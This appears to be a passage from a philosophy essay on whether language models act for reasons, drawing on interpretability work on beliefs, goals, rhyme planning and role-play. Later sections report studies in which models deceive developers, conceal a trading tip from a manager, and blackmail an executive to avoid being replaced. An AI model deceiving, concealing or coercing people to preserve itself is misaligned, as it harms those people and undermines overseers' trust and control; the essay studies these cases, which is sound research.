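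### Prayers for rain

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), Tiehen objects more broadly that language models cannot learn about causes at all. He relies on computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing something and bringing it about.

Rain, the subject of Tiehen's example, can be correlated with an event that doesn't cause it. In church records from Murcia, Spain, for 1600 to 1836, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. So P(rain | prayer) is greater than P(rain). The economists who studied the records think this is because droughts lead people to pray and, in this region, also tend to end in rain, not because prayers bring rain. If so, starting to pray wouldn't make rain more likely. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | do(prayer)), the probability of rain if someone intervenes to make the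 prayer happen, is no greater than P(rain).

The records fit both explanations, and more records of the same kind would not decide between them. Pearl concludes that no person or machine can learn about causes from statistics without starting from some causal assumptions. Tiehen assumes this is true and applies it to language models, which normally start with no such assumptions. He adds that understanding minds requires understanding causes, because beliefs and desires cause behaviour. On this argument, a model might learn how the word "pain" combines with other words, but it could not understand pain. It also could not assert anything, if asserting means intending to cause a belief in one's listener.

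Tiehen's argument concerns what a model can understand, not whether its own states are only associated with its outputs, and it is compatible with everything that Li and colleagues found. He takes no stand on whether models have intentions in general, but argues that they cannot have intentions about anyone's state of mind. If he is right, a model could not tell someone to take an umbrella in order to make her believe that she will need one. In our terms, every model would lack some reasons but could have others.

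The argument is weakest where it applies Pearl's result to language models. The church records contain only prayers and rainfall, but the text that models learn from also contains people's conclusions about causes, including reports of experiments and the economists' own explanation of the prayers. A pupil can learn that droughts cause the prayers by reading it, without running an experiment. Tiehen might reply that the pupil, unlike the model, already knows what a cause is. The argument would then depend on whether a model could acquire that concept from text, which Pearl's result about two explanations of one set of records doesn't settle.

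There is also some indirect evidence on the other side. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study by Musker and Pavlick, who asked GPT-4 whether various objects counted as, for example, a mop. People's answers to such questions depend on why somebody made the object, but more strongly on whether it has the physical structure to do the job. We would expect this if people think about how mops work, since the maker's purpose affects the cleaning only through the structure. GPT-4's answers followed a very similar pattern. Musker and Pavlick studied only its answers, not its internal states, and did not conclude that it has a causal model.

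Tiehen says it would count against his view if models regularly lied to people or threatened them to achieve their goals, because such behaviour would be much better evidence of an understanding of minds than success in psychological tests. He found the evidence of it underwhelming, but he mentions a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which a model appeared to deceive its developers. Shkolnikov's interventions provide the same sort of evidence, since they showed that what the recipient knows can affect whether a model favours a misleading answer.

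### Facts that decide a choice

A cruder way to test whether a fact matters to a model is to change it in the prompt. Jia (2026) did this on a large scale in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*. Each model had to choose one of six actions, such as option A, option B, a veto or a delay. The prompt contained one decisive piece of information and many irrelevant details. Jia fixed the right action in advance and tested whether the model's choice changed with the decisive information and stayed the same when only irrelevant details changed.

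In the strictest test, Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time when the prompt included the decisive information and 3.7% of the time when only that information was missing. A model that favoured certain actions regardless of the prompt, or responded only to the task's general format, would not have shown this difference.

In a further test, Jia gave two models, gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max, only the decisive information, and they chose correctly every time. But that information included the code of the right action, so the models only needed to copy it. This is like handing someone a note that says "umbrella" instead of telling her that rain is coming and letting her work out what to bring.

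When Jia replaced the decisive information with information from a different case, gpt-5.4-mini still followed it 96% of the time. Its choices depended on the information, but hardly on whether it applied. By contrast, a person who takes an umbrella because of the forecast would normally stop to check on learning that the forecast was for another city.

Jia also tested six models on a more realistic task, in which they read 300 reports of software faults and had to find the file that needed changing for each. A measure of how closely a model's choices followed the decisive information helped predict whether it succeeded. A statistical model without this measure ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 87.3% of the time, and adding the measure raised this to 93.5%.

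Jia does not claim that the results show agency or reveal what happens inside a model. Jia uses "causal" to mean that the experimenter changed the prompt. The results make it hard to maintain that the facts in a model's prompt generally have no effect on its choices, but they cannot show whether a fact affected a choice through a belief. To find that out, an experimenter has to change the model's internal state, as in the Othello and Dallas experiments.

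### Half a reason

Those two experiments are the strongest evidence against the sceptic so far, because they bear on missing, idle and deviant reasons alike. The experimenters found a state with the relevant content, changed it, and got an output that matched the new content. At least in these cases, the belief existed, could control the output, and did so in a way that fitted its content. Next-token prediction does not prevent this. Whether a given belief was at work in a given output is a separate question, as the late Othello positions and Kwon's birdhouses show.

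But a belief is only part of what Davidson called a primary reason, which also includes a pro attitude, such as a desire or a goal. If you believe it will rain and want someone to stay dry, it makes sense to recommend an umbrella. If you want her to get soaked, the same belief makes it sensible to tell her to leave the umbrella at home. If you do not care either way, the belief gives you no reason to say anything.

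Othello-GPT represents the board accurately but has no aim of winning. Suppose that C4 and D3 are legal moves and A1 is not. The model's representation of the board explains why it gives C4 and D3 a high probability and A1 almost none. But the model learned from random games, so nothing in its training favoured good moves over bad ones. If a random draw then picks C4, the model has no reason for playing C4 rather than D3.

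Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games, in which the players were presumably trying to win. By altering this version's representation of the board, they found that its choice of move depended on many squares that were irrelevant to whether the move was legal. We would expect this of a player who thinks about strategy, but also of a good predictor of such players, which might represent the whole board accurately and have no preference about who wins. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to leave the represented board unchanged and look for a goal to alter.

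## Goals and plans inside the model

Goals are harder to find in a language model than beliefs about a board. An experimenter knows which disc is on which square and can look for internal states that match. A goal concerns something that may never happen, so she has to recognise it by its effects.

### Describing and directing

A belief should fit the world, whereas an intention should make the world fit it. Williams illustrates the difference in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* with the example of someone who finds no beer in the fridge. If they believed there was beer there, they should drop the belief, but if they intend there to be beer there, they should go and buy some.

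Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes descriptive states, which carry information about the world, from directive states, which shape what a system does. A state can be both, but a directive state need not represent anything. For example, the heart's contractions spread oxygen and nutrients around the body, yet it would be odd to call them a command to spread oxygen. Ward calls such a state a trigger because it reliably causes one specific behaviour.

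On Ward's account, a directive state represents an outcome only if it can help bring that outcome about through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. If she always goes to the shop, her intention still counts, provided she would have tried something else had the shop been shut. The state's contribution must also be specific, meaning that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. The parts of the brain that keep a person upright help her throw a ball, but they do not represent throwing because their contribution is not specific in this way.

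In the umbrella case, a state that only made the word "umbrella" more likely would be a trigger. If the state represented the goal of keeping the user dry, it would also lead the model to give other advice when an umbrella would not help.

However, it can be hard to say what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those count as two different ways of moving blood, the heart passes the test. Ward suggests that the answer may depend on what researchers want to explain, or on which differences matter to the part of the system that uses the state, but does not settle the question. The question is pressing for language models because their outputs nearly always differ in wording, and rewording the same advice is hardly a different way of keeping someone dry.

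Some philosophers who follow David Lewis hold almost the opposite view, that a signal is more like a command the more tightly it is tied to one response. Ward replies that they assume the signal represents something and ask only whether it is a command or a report. The same assumption can't be made here, because the sceptic doubts that a model represents any outcome.

### Five marks of an intention

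In a preprint called *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Williams compares internal states of language models with five properties that philosophers, especially Michael Bratman, have associated with intentions:

- Directive function: the state serves to make the world match its content.
- Distance in time: an intention can concern retirement in thirty years as well as clicking one's fingers now.
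- Abstraction: it can leave details open, as an intention to get a well-paid job does.
- Commitment: it settles what to do. Somebody can want chocolate cake and also want to lose weight, but once she intends to eat the cake she has chosen, and she will not normally reopen the question without a reason.
- Planning: it shapes other intentions. Someone who intends to go on holiday next summer has to arrange tickets, and cannot sensibly intend to be at work that week.

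Williams treats these as typical features of intentions, not as a definition, so a state can resemble an intention in some ways and not in others. The abstract on PhilPeople describes such a mixed result, based on one case about carrying out a task and another about writing a rhyme.

### A state that carries a task

Given the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", most people would continue with "down". Language models can do this too, without being told that the task is to give opposites. Todd and colleagues looked for the internal states behind this ability. They picked out the attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) that mattered most to a task, averaged each one's output over many examples, and added up the averages to get what they called a function vector.

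Researchers added a vector for opposites while a model processed the single word "common", with no examples before it, and the model produced "rare". They also found vectors for translating English words into Spanish and for naming the capitals of countries.

Adding a function vector makes the model perform the task, so the vector has a directive effect. But the same state might also describe the text, roughly as one whose words come in opposite pairs. A model produces no tokens while it reads a prompt, so a state active at that point has no output to direct yet. Williams suggests that the state may be descriptive while the model reads and directive while it writes.

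"Function" can also mean more than having an effect. On teleosemantic theories, a state's function depends on why selection kept it. In pre-training, a model predicts text that it does not write, so training may have kept the vector because it improved predictions. Producing opposites could then be a side effect. This worry is smaller for models that also generated text during training. Williams therefore thinks that some language models, but not others, may have states with directive function in this sense.

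Function vectors are also less abstract than they first seem. According to *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), they steer a model well when the new question has the same format as the examples they came from, but less well when the format or language changes. Vectors built from a different set of attention heads represented "opposite" more abstractly and generalised better across languages and question types, but had less effect on the output.

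The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku were more favourable. Researchers at Anthropic extracted a state for "opposite" and a state for "synonym" from English prompts. When they replaced the "opposite" state with the "synonym" state, the model gave synonyms in French and Chinese as well as English, although they had to make the new state about six times as strong as usual. How abstract a task state is may depend on the model and on how researchers extract it.

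It is unclear whether a function vector passes Ward's test. It leads to "down" after "up" and to "rare" after "common", which could count as different ways of producing an opposite. But a calculator's square-root key also gives a different result for each number, and it never has to work around an obstacle. A rhyme is a better test because the words before it have to lead up to it.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

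The Anthropic researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that states for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme in advance, instead of adding one plausible word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

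When the researchers suppressed the state for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that they also tried suppressing a state for words that rhyme with "it". The line then ended in "jaguar", which suits a hungry animal but does not rhyme. In a test on 25 other poems, they added a state for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its next line with that word 70% of the time.

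A change in the last word alone would prove little, because the state might only make "habit" more likely when a line is about to end, without affecting any earlier words. That would make it a trigger in Ward's sense. The words in the middle of the line are better evidence because they do not have to rhyme. "Like a starving" leads well to "rabbit" but poorly to "habit". If changing the planned word also changes the words leading up to it, then the state affects the line through suitable means.

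A sceptic can still suggest that the middle of the line changes because of word association. Perhaps a state for "rabbit" raises the probability of words people tend to write near "rabbit".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this in *What's the Plan?*, using 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They steered the models towards families of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", instead of single words. They had 105 first lines for each of ten families. They calculated the average difference between two families in a model's internal states at the end of the first line, then added one and a half times that difference to the state at a single token there. They did not intervene on the second line.

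Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one, though some of the models weakest at rhyming did clearly worse. In one example, the first line ended in "a bird's wing" and Gemma 2 9B continued, "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote, "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Words that end in "-ight" share no topic, so association between topics is a less natural explanation here. Maar and colleagues also tested whether the middle of the line led up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In one case this left "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that the next word should rhyme with "brick". Every model supplied a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. The rate for lines written under steering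 was close to the rate for lines written without it.

Maar and colleagues found something similar when models answered questions. English speakers say "an eye" but "a heart", so the article depends on the noun after it. When the researchers steered models towards a noun beginning with a consonant, all 23 models used "a" more often and "an" less often. Association between topics cannot explain this, because "a" and "an" mean the same thing. The effects were weaker in small models, but even those with a billion parameters showed signs of preparing for a later word.

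### Where the plan is

However, the steering may have changed the model's record of the word it had to rhyme with, rather than a plan. Maar and colleagues usually got the best results by adding their vector at the last word of the first line. This may have made the model process "wing" as though it were "night". Such a change would resemble the one Li and colleagues made to a disc on the Othello board, and would have left the model's goal of rhyming as it was.

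Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that most models keep relying on the rhyme word in the first line. They studied Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced this state with the corresponding one from a couplet with a different rhyme.

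When the state at the line break was replaced, Gemma 3 27B ended the second line in the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In all the other models, that state carried information about the rhyme, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the state at the rhyme word did change how their second lines ended.

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates ranged from 40 to 90%. But Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a marked effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Experiments have thus shown that a state at the line break controls the rhyme in three models, the two Gemma models and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

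A poet can prepare for a rhyme without choosing the last word in advance, by looking back at the line above before writing each word. Most of these models may do something similar. The deletion test is still evidence against pure improvisation, because the models' middle words lead up to the rhyme. But the test cannot show that the models contain a state representing the particular word they are heading for.

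Whether a model looks ahead also seems to depend on the task. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later tokens in ordinary text. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency. In the couplets, probes predicted the rhyme far better, though it was also about eight tokens away on average.

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that probes can predict features of a whole response, such as its length or the choice of a character in a story, before the model has written it. Some of these features may follow from the prompt without the model having a goal. For example, hard questions tend to get long answers, so a probe that predicts length might be detecting only that the question is hard.

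### Aiming at an outcome

A couplet is finished within a few words, and its goal is a property of the text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language model on a longer task, moving through a two-dimensional grid towards a goal. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones while varying the grid's size, the number of obstacles and the structure of the goal. The model's performance depended on the task's difficulty, but remained good under changes that left the difficulty the same.

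An agent that gets round different arrangements of obstacles reaches one outcome through different behaviours, as Ward's account requires. But Ward also points out that a flexible system can contain many states that represent nothing. Good navigation therefore does not identify the state that represents the goal, so the researchers examined the model's internal states as well as its moves. To show that a state representing the goal directs the agent, an experimenter would have to change it to represent a different square, leave the written instructions unchanged, and see whether the agent takes a sensible path to the new square.

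Behaviour can also help to show which of several outcomes an agent was aiming at. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of intention in 2024 that works by imagining the outcome guaranteed. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some alternative course of action would have been at least as good for it, had that alternative been certain to bring about the same outcome:

value of what the agent did ≤ value of the alternative with the outcome guaranteed

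The values are averages over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The full definition also uses the smallest set of outcomes that makes the alternative good enough, so that not every side effect counts as intended.

Suppose that keeping the user dry is worth 10 points to a model and that making her carry an umbrella subtracts 1. In the rain, recommending the umbrella is worth 9 and telling her to leave it at home is worth 0. If she were certain to stay dry anyway, telling her to leave it would be worth 10, so the model would stop recommending it. This shows that the model intended to keep her dry. Now suppose that an umbrella shop's chatbot gets 10 points for recommending an umbrella and none for keeping the user dry. It would still recommend the umbrella if she were certain to stay dry, because telling her to leave it would still be worth 0. The chatbot therefore did not intend to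 keep her dry.

The same test distinguishes between Larry's two desires. He would have stayed at home if the barber had offered to come to his house, but he would still have gone to the shop if somebody had given him a bottle of cream soda. An experimenter could run this test on a model by adding to the prompt that the user will be driven from door to door and checking whether the model still recommends an umbrella.

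But the definition gives the wrong answer about Davidson's climber. Holding on would have been just as good for him if he had been guaranteed to be rid of the weight either way, so the definition implies that he intended to be rid of it by loosening his hold. Because the definition assumes that he chose to loosen his hold, it can help identify the purpose of a choice, but it cannot detect a fault in how the goal led to the behaviour.

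### When something is in the way

The rhyme experiments come closer to detecting such a fault, because the researchers changed an internal state. If the state for "rabbit" worked like the climber's nerves, the model would less often have written a line that suited the poem and ended in "rabbit". After a line about moonlight, it wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit", and after one about a bot named Claude, it wrote that the bot "loved to chat like a rabbit". The 70% success rate is far too high to be luck, given how many words the model could have ended on.

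Frankfurt's test is whether the agent is ready to correct its behaviour. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model's preferred ending, the model still rhymed with "grab it" by ending the line with "habit" and changing the words that led up to it. The model thus achieved the same goal with two different lines.

This shows flexibility, but it may not show correction, because the researchers intervened before the line began and the model may only have had to choose a different plan. A test of correction would change the text halfway through the line, so that the model had to adjust to a disruption. If the line now read "His hunger was like a stubborn", a model that was guiding its output towards a rhyme should give up on "rabbit" and write "habit". In the grid, the experimenter could put up a wall after the agent had set off.

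Suppressing the rhyme itself produced a line ending in "jaguar", which made sense but did not rhyme. The intervention therefore removed one aim and left the others in place, rather than simply breaking the model's ability to write. We would expect this if the suppressed state represented a goal, and it is hard to explain if suppressing it only disturbed the model generally.

### Rabbit or habit

Williams thinks commitment is the criterion that language models meet least well. A traveller may want to visit Denmark, Thailand and the United States, but she does not intend to spend the same fortnight in all three. In the model, states for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are active together, and all of them seem to affect the words that follow. Because the system samples its tokens, the same poem may end differently on another run. Williams suspects the problem is fundamental, since these networks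 always have many states active at once and pushing the output in roughly the right direction is often enough.

Friedman and Duede reply that people keep alternatives open too. We often have a Plan B, and choose a way of carrying out Plan A that would let us switch. A model that is heading for "rabbit" while "habit" still affects its wording might be doing the same. But a person with a Plan B has decided which plan is Plan A. To find such a decision in a model, researchers would have to show that "habit" takes over only when "rabbit" becomes unavailable. So far, the evidence fits both a fallback and two tendencies that compete until one wins.

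The model's own text may provide some of the missing commitment. Once the model has written "like a starving", it cannot take the words back, and "habit" no longer makes sense. Its options narrow as it writes, even if no internal state ever determined which ending it would choose. This commitment is weaker than a person's, because it starts only with the first word that rules something out.

The time spans are also modest. Friedman and Duede report that, in Williams's cases, the states can concern tokens at least ten positions ahead, whereas people can plan for retirement decades ahead. The evidence for planning is better, at least for Claude's rhymes. The state for rhyming with "it" promotes states for particular words, which then shape the line, much as a plan for a holiday leads to plans to buy tickets.

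These weaknesses support the sceptic's case less than they might seem to. Davidson's primary reason requires a pro attitude, which can be a mere desire, and people can have conflicting desires at the same time. States for "rabbit" and "habit" could therefore serve as goals even if they are not intentions.

The other half of the reason would be a belief that "like a starving" is a good way to get to "rabbit". The model may have such a belief, or training may have given it only a habit of writing words that prepare for a rhyme. An experimenter could test this by keeping the goal fixed and changing what the model believes will achieve it. For example, she might tell the model that "starving" can describe only wolves in this poem, and see whether it finds another way to "rabbit". Even if it did, the wish for a rhyme might belong to the poet whose work the model was continuing, rather than to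 the model.

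## Whether the reasons belong to the model or to a speaker it imitates

A sceptic can generalise the doubt about the poet's wish. On this view, some states in the model represent a goal and others a belief, and they shape the text because of what they represent, but the goal and the belief belong to a speaker the model is imitating. When a chatbot recommends an umbrella, the model has worked out that a helpful adviser would want the user to stay dry. The model itself does not want this, just as Shakespeare did not want King Duncan dead when he wrote Macbeth's lines.

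The sceptic's best fallback is to say that the reasons belong to a speaker the model imitates, because this is compatible with all the experiments on beliefs and goals. But it gives up the charge of deviance, since the sceptic now claims that the model has no reasons of its own, rather than that its reasons cause its output in the wrong way.

### Inferring an author

Two claims in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) together support this position. The first is that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers roughly what the text's author believes, wants and intends. The second is that the states representing these inferences help cause the words that follow, so they are related to the text as a speaker's own states are to what she says.

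Andreas illustrates the claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, others believe a different set, and the rest believe both, even though the sets contradict each other in places. Each article has a single author and never mentions that author's type. Andreas trained a small model on 10,000 such articles. A probe could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the model in the average state for the first type of author, 89% of the statements it produced were ones those authors believe.

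In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable, and the researchers could make the model write praise or complaints by fixing that unit's value high or low.

Andreas does not conclude that such a model wants to praise anything. The encyclopedia model, taken as a whole, is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, Andreas says, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. If the training text comes from people who disagree, the only beliefs present are those of the author the model is representing at the time.

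The model also does not start with a particular author to imitate. Suppose it has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and random sampling produces "sentient" as the next word. To continue plausibly, it now has to write as somebody who believes that rutabagas are sentient. So chance can select the speaker, whose beliefs then shape the rest of the text.

The speaker also affects whether the model uses what it has learned. Andreas describes a test by Lin and colleagues made up of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of a model's answers were true with an ordinary prompt. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully about them, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the questions. On some questions, then, the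 model could produce the right answer but gave a wrong one because it suited the speaker it was imitating.

### Actors, forgers and ghostwriters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) recommends describing everything a chatbot does as role-play. We can then use everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character without attributing human characteristics to the model. For example, if a chatbot appears to deceive someone, we can say it is playing a deceptive character.

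However, people who play roles differ in how they relate to the reasons they represent. An actor playing Macbeth thinks a great deal about Macbeth's ambition, and this affects how he says every line, but he only attributes the ambition to Macbeth. He pauses before a line because he wants to perform well and thinks an ambitious man would hesitate there. He isn't trying to achieve what Macbeth wants, so he would not look for a sharper dagger if the stage dagger bent.

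A forger who fakes a letter from Darwin has to work out what Darwin would have wanted from the person he was writing to, but the forger only wants to sell the letter. If the buyer wrongly thinks Darwin never abbreviated words, the forger will write every word in full, even where Darwin would have abbreviated.

A ghostwriter whom a mayor pays to write a speech in favour of a new bypass may privately think the bypass is a waste of money, and so not share the mayor's beliefs. But she picks arguments because they are likely to persuade the audience, including some that would never have occurred to the mayor. When she hears that residents are worried about noise, she adds a paragraph about it. While she works on the speech, persuading the audience is her goal too, even if she adopted that goal for the fee.

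A represented goal becomes the performer's own when she uses her own beliefs to achieve it, instead of only working out what the other person would do. The actor does not meet this condition for Macbeth's goal, nor does the forger for Darwin's, but both still act for reasons. If a model were like an actor, its outputs could all be actions whose purpose was to portray a character.

To avoid this, the sceptic has to say that the model portrays characters without aiming to. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes such a view, on which a model is like an operating system that runs a simulation. The characters in the simulation may pursue goals, but the system that runs them has none. On the view at the other extreme, the model is an alien creature that has its own goals and plays the helpful assistant only to serve them. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view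 is closest to the truth.

### Where the character and the model disagree

To test whether a model shares a character's beliefs, researchers need a character who has false beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models speak as historical figures such as Darwin, who would probably have accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. They used a probe that separates true statements from false ones, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

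In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions and answers in the voice of each figure. The model then identified itself as the figure about 98% of the time. But the false statements that the figure would have believed moved only 0.05 towards the true end of the scale. When the researchers had the model assert one of these statements and then asked whether it was sure, it stood by the statement only 14% of the time. The model seems to relate to the figure's beliefs as an actor relates to a character's.

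The effect was larger when the researchers also trained the model to follow a written description of each figure's outlook, and then on descriptions of itself that it had generated in character. After this training, the false statements moved 0.12 towards the true end, and the model stood by them 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may measure something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. If it does measure something like belief, a model can begin by playing a character and come to share some of the character's beliefs.

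There is less evidence about goals. *ANIMASK* (2026) replayed stories in which models played characters, and had the model make each decision again without the character description. Where the two choices differed, the model was more cautious without the description. But when the description called for crossing a line, the character did so at about four in five decision points. The caution may come from a goal of the model's own, or from another character that it plays by default.

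Marks and colleagues tested whether the preferences of the default character, which they call the Assistant, affect text that the Assistant is not writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant the model would get a question about dice, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

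This counts against the claim that a preference belongs only to the character who is speaking, since here the user was speaking. However, Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters. The model may also have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like.

### When a guess becomes evidence

As the rutabaga example suggests, a model that imitates people can produce an output first and acquire the matching belief afterwards. Ortega and colleagues analysed this problem in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), using a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog.

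Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. A model learns from records of an expert who has inside information and picks the box with the prize 90% of the time. The records show which box the expert picked and what was in it, but not the inside information. The model must now pick a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, and a random draw produces "left".

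If the expert had picked the left box, this would be good evidence about the prize:

P(prize on the left | expert picks left) = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

But the model's pick came from a random draw that had nothing to do with the prize. In Pearl's notation for interventions, the right calculation is:

P(prize on the left | do(pick left)) = 0.5

A model that has only learned to predict the records makes the first calculation, because "left" looks the same in the text whoever wrote it. After drawing "left", it assigns a 90% probability to the prize being on the left. If it had drawn "right", it would have assigned the same probability to the prize being on the right.

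This is the reverse of acting for a reason. The model came to believe the prize was in the left box by picking that box, so it did not pick the box because of the belief. It may still cite the belief if somebody asks for its reason. The climber's case is different, because he had his wish before his hands opened, whereas the model had no relevant belief before it picked.

However, the belief can be a reason for what the model writes next. If the model then advises someone to bet on the left box, it may do so because it represents the prize as being there. The belief is unfounded, but a gambler who bets on a hunch he has talked himself into also acts for a reason. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a model guesses that a research paper's author is called Maxwell, then treats the name in its own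 answer as information and keeps defending it.

The error also occurs only when the expert knew something that the model cannot see. If the text says where the prize is, the expert's pick adds no information, and the two calculations give the same result. The same is usually true of advice about an umbrella, because the user has mentioned the forecast. The box problem therefore does not support a claim about every output.

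Sometimes a model is right to treat its own output as settling a question. Shkolnikov let a random draw decide which secret option a model had chosen in a guessing game, and added the result to the conversation. The model's later answers favoured that option in about 99% of cases. The model was not deluded, because the draw made that option the secret one. Similarly, an undecided diner who blurts out "soup" learns her order from her own words and can reasonably act on it.

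Training can remove the error. Ortega and colleagues propose that the model should choose its own actions during training and see the results, while an expert reveals what the right action would have been. They show that recordings of experts are not enough in general, because they leave out what the experts knew. Douglas and colleagues found that further training on a model's own actions also works, without an expert. They used a game in which a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches, and only the experts know the right settings for five of them. The model at first tended to predict that its guesses had opened the lock, but the further training reduced a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. The model was small and the data artificial, but chatbots also train on their own outputs in post-training.

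Douglas and colleagues describe a related mistake about the future. In a game with three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners start with a diamond, because most players who start with one choose a heart later and lose. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two times in three, although it would choose the other two diamonds correctly if it started with one.

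Such a model chooses as if someone else, less competent, were going to make its later moves. This gives a precise meaning to the complaint that a model's reasons are not its own. The complaint need not always apply, because Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated training on the model's own successful games removes the mistake in the limit.

### Giving the reasons to the character

Perhaps the reasons belong to the character. Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *What's it like to be a chat?* that the characters in conversations with chatbots have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. They compare these characters with those in Dungeons and Dragons. A player called Roberta plays a ruthless queen who snaps at a bard whenever he speaks out of turn. To predict what happens in the game, we need to know what the queen wants, which may be quite different from what Roberta wants.

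Keeling and Street reply to Jonathan Birch, who thinks that such characters are illusions. Birch points out that different data centres may handle successive steps of one conversation, connected only by the transcript. A patient who sees a new doctor at each visit would not accept that good notes made them all the same doctor. Keeling and Street answer that copies of a model, unlike successive doctors, have exactly the same dispositions. They also argue that the character's mind arises from how the user and the model each keep track of what the character thinks, and was never inside the model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers similarly holds that we talk to "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and are tied to a conversation rather than to the model in the abstract.

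If a character can act for reasons, the sceptic's conclusion that no output is an action is false, whether or not the model can act for reasons. But Keeling and Street's main argument is that we need to refer to the character's mental states to predict the conversation. Good predictions did not establish why Larry went to the barber. The queen's irritation affects the game only because Roberta and the other player think about it. Likewise, a character's wish to keep the user dry can affect the advice only if something in the model, such as a representation of that wish, helps to cause it.

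The model seems to use some of these representations for several characters. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports an experiment in which an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an email assistant that a company was about to replace. The same internal pattern for desperation became active when the model read an executive's desperate emails and when it wrote Alex's response. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of cases. Strengthening the desperation pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening a pattern for calm made it less common.

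The sceptic needs a clear difference between states the model attributes to someone and states it is in itself. Here the same pattern represented another person's desperation while the model was reading and drove the model's choices while it was writing. This doesn't show that the model itself was desperate, since the pattern follows whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. But it suggests that we shouldn't expect the model's own goals to be stored separately from the goals it attributes to others, and should instead distinguish them by how the model uses them.

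An output can also serve a purpose that belongs to no character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who is well informed, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could comply by switching from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Neither character would be concealing anything, because the answer would come from Bob, who doesn't know about those Olympics. If no other state in the model represents the aim of concealment, only the developers had that reason for the denial.

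### Goals that come from somebody else

Shkolnikov ran an experiment to find out whose objective a model follows. Two models played Alpha, a trading system that had used a secret tip and had to report to a manager called Amy. The preference for concealing the tip was higher when Amy did not already know about it than when she did, by 33 percentage points in one model and 13 in the other. The difference was much smaller when the question was negatively worded.

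The role of an objective was less clear. Telling the models that Alpha's aim was to maximise returns increased concealment by 12 and 9 points when concealment protected the profits. When concealment cost money, an agent with that aim should have concealed the tip less often, but the instruction still increased concealment by 3 and 4 points. In another test, the models received a score of their own that conflicted with Alpha's profits, and both influenced the answers. Shkolnikov treats these comparisons as exploratory. They suggest that an objective in the prompt can affect the output, though not always in a way that serves that objective.

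Even a perfect result would not convince Shkolnikov that the objective was the model's own, because the objective could have come from the prompt or the training data. Shkolnikov compares the model to someone reading out a misleading script written by another person.

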